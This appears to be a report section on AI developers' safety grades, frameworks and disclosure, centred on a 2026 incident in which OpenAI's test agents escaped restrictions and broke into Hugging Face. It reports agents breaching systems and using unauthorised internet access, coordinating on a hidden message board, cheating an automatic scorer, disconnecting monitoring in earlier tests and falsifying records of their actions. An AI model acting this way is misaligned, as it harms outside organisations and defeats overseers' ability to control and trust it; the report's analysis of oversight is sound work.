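| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

Every company scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety, so a high transparency score would be a poor guide to whether a developer is prepared for more dangerous models. The two grades are not fully independent, because the experts could judge a company's practice only from what it published, what it told them and what others had reported. A careful but secretive company might therefore receive a low grade for both.

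Companies that received bad grades did not reliably improve them. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades. By the following summer, Meta's grade had risen slightly, while DeepSeek and xAI had dropped to an F. Small changes may also reflect the experts' judgement, since they choose their own weights and the institute does not publish their individual grades.

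### Fuller frameworks and weaker promises

SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026, and penalties under the EU's AI Act were due to begin that August. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as these deadlines approached. The timing suggests that these laws led developers to disclose more, but some frameworks still had no numerical risk thresholds or independent audits.

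Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers scored 11.2 points higher on the 2025 transparency index than those that did not. But Wan and colleagues believe the code was too new to have affected how much companies disclosed, so the companies that signed were probably more open already.

Some commitments in the frameworks became weaker even as the frameworks grew. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

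Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The condition suggests Anthropic was concerned that stopping alone would let a less careful rival get ahead. Anthropic also promised to publish more under the new policy, which relies on public safety roadmaps and risk reports. The institute's reviewers want it to restore the original pledge.

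The effect of dropping the pledge to pause depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. If it would have carried on anyway, the pledge was an overstatement, and dropping it made the company's claims more accurate without making its models less safe. If it would have paused, its safety practice is now weaker. SB 53's penalties for broken promises may have encouraged the change, but competition could explain it equally well.

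### A disputed promise

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without promised safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework required extra protection against deception and sabotage by models with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that this model was the first to reach that level.

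OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested this one could not, although it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. OpenAI had already explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

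Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. (Encode's president was one of the experts who graded OpenAI for the AI Safety Index.) California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The accusation does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. But the Midas Project was able to compare the framework with the safety report, which shows how publication can make a promise easier to check. If OpenAI responds by limiting the rule to models that can work independently, it will be easier to hold accountable but will have promised less.

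### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's earlier statements.

| When | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
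| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | August |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responded to an outage caused by agents, and tests later resumed | August |
| From 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to the intrusion | 21 July, from OpenAI |

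OpenAI's investigators told Hugging Face once they had made the connection, and OpenAI informed the public within about a day. But some staff had seen warning signs in late May, more than two months before the public heard about them. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Whether OpenAI "knew" earlier therefore depends on whether the knowledge of those staff counts as the company's.

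The accounts also differ on who discovered the intrusion. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had found the unusual activity, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it on Hugging Face's systems. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) that OpenAI identified its agents as responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI found the activity on its own network but its alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

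The attorneys general cite a Reuters report of 24 July, based on sources familiar with OpenAI, that described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was under significant pressure to explain more. This pressure may have contributed to the disclosure, but OpenAI had already said on 21 July that it would publish further findings.

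Early accounts can be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack, the data involved and the role of third parties. A monitor that punished every early mistake might lead companies to delay warnings until they were certain.

The incident also changed OpenAI's public position on regulation. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

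### What outside investigators added

OpenAI let METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI's first statement said the agents had broken in to find test solutions, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

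Some of the findings were more favorable to OpenAI than its first account. OpenAI had named both an internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, but Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigators also found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. However, the agents had deliberately falsified records of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts, in tests that were easy to notice.

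METR took no payment and reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. However, the investigation covered only agent behaviour related to the attack, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own investigation. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not confirm the claims in it.

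The agreed dates left out the period in late May when OpenAI staff first saw warning signs. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew beforehand. OpenAI says it has since tightened internet restrictions, improved monitoring and delayed some training runs. Outsiders would need further access to confirm these changes in safety practice.

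### Why more reports do not prove deterrence

Other developers have had similar incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look for such cases or to publish ones it knew about, but the dates alone do not establish either. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

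The number of incidents that developers disclose depends on how many happen, how many they notice and how many they choose to report. If 20 incidents happen in a year, and developers notice half of them and publish half of those, the public hears of 5. If the public hears of 10 the next year, developers may have become more honest or more watchful, or their agents may have misbehaved twice as often.

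The Hugging Face case is especially weak evidence that monitoring deters concealment, because the victim had announced the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its role secret for long. A better test would use incidents that only the developer knew about, but researchers could not count the ones that developers successfully hid.

New laws, growing competition and more capable models all arrived during the same period. There are also only a few leading developers, so researchers have no large group of similar, unmonitored companies to compare them with.

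### Testing claims within the same report

Because there are few companies to compare, researchers could compare claims within one developer's safety report. Before the developer writes the report, the researchers would randomly choose half of its planned topics and announce that an outside laboratory will check those. After publication, the laboratory would check every claim it could test, including those on the other topics. If checking deters overstatement, claims on the announced topics should be more accurate than claims on the others.

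If 80% of claims are accurate without a warning and 90% with one, researchers would need about 400 claims, half of them on announced topics, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten reports with 40 testable claims each might be enough, or somewhat more if errors cluster within reports.

A developer might move its effort from the other topics to the announced ones. Researchers could detect this by also checking some reports without warning. As in the proposed experiment on factory emissions, they would also have to track claims that disappeared or became vague, and inspect the safeguards themselves.

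Studying how developers disclose incidents requires a different method. METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. If each log recorded when staff noticed an incident, when managers learned of it and when the company told those affected, researchers could measure the delays. They could then search a random sample of test records for incidents missing from the log. That would separate the incidents a developer failed to notice from those it noticed but did not disclose.
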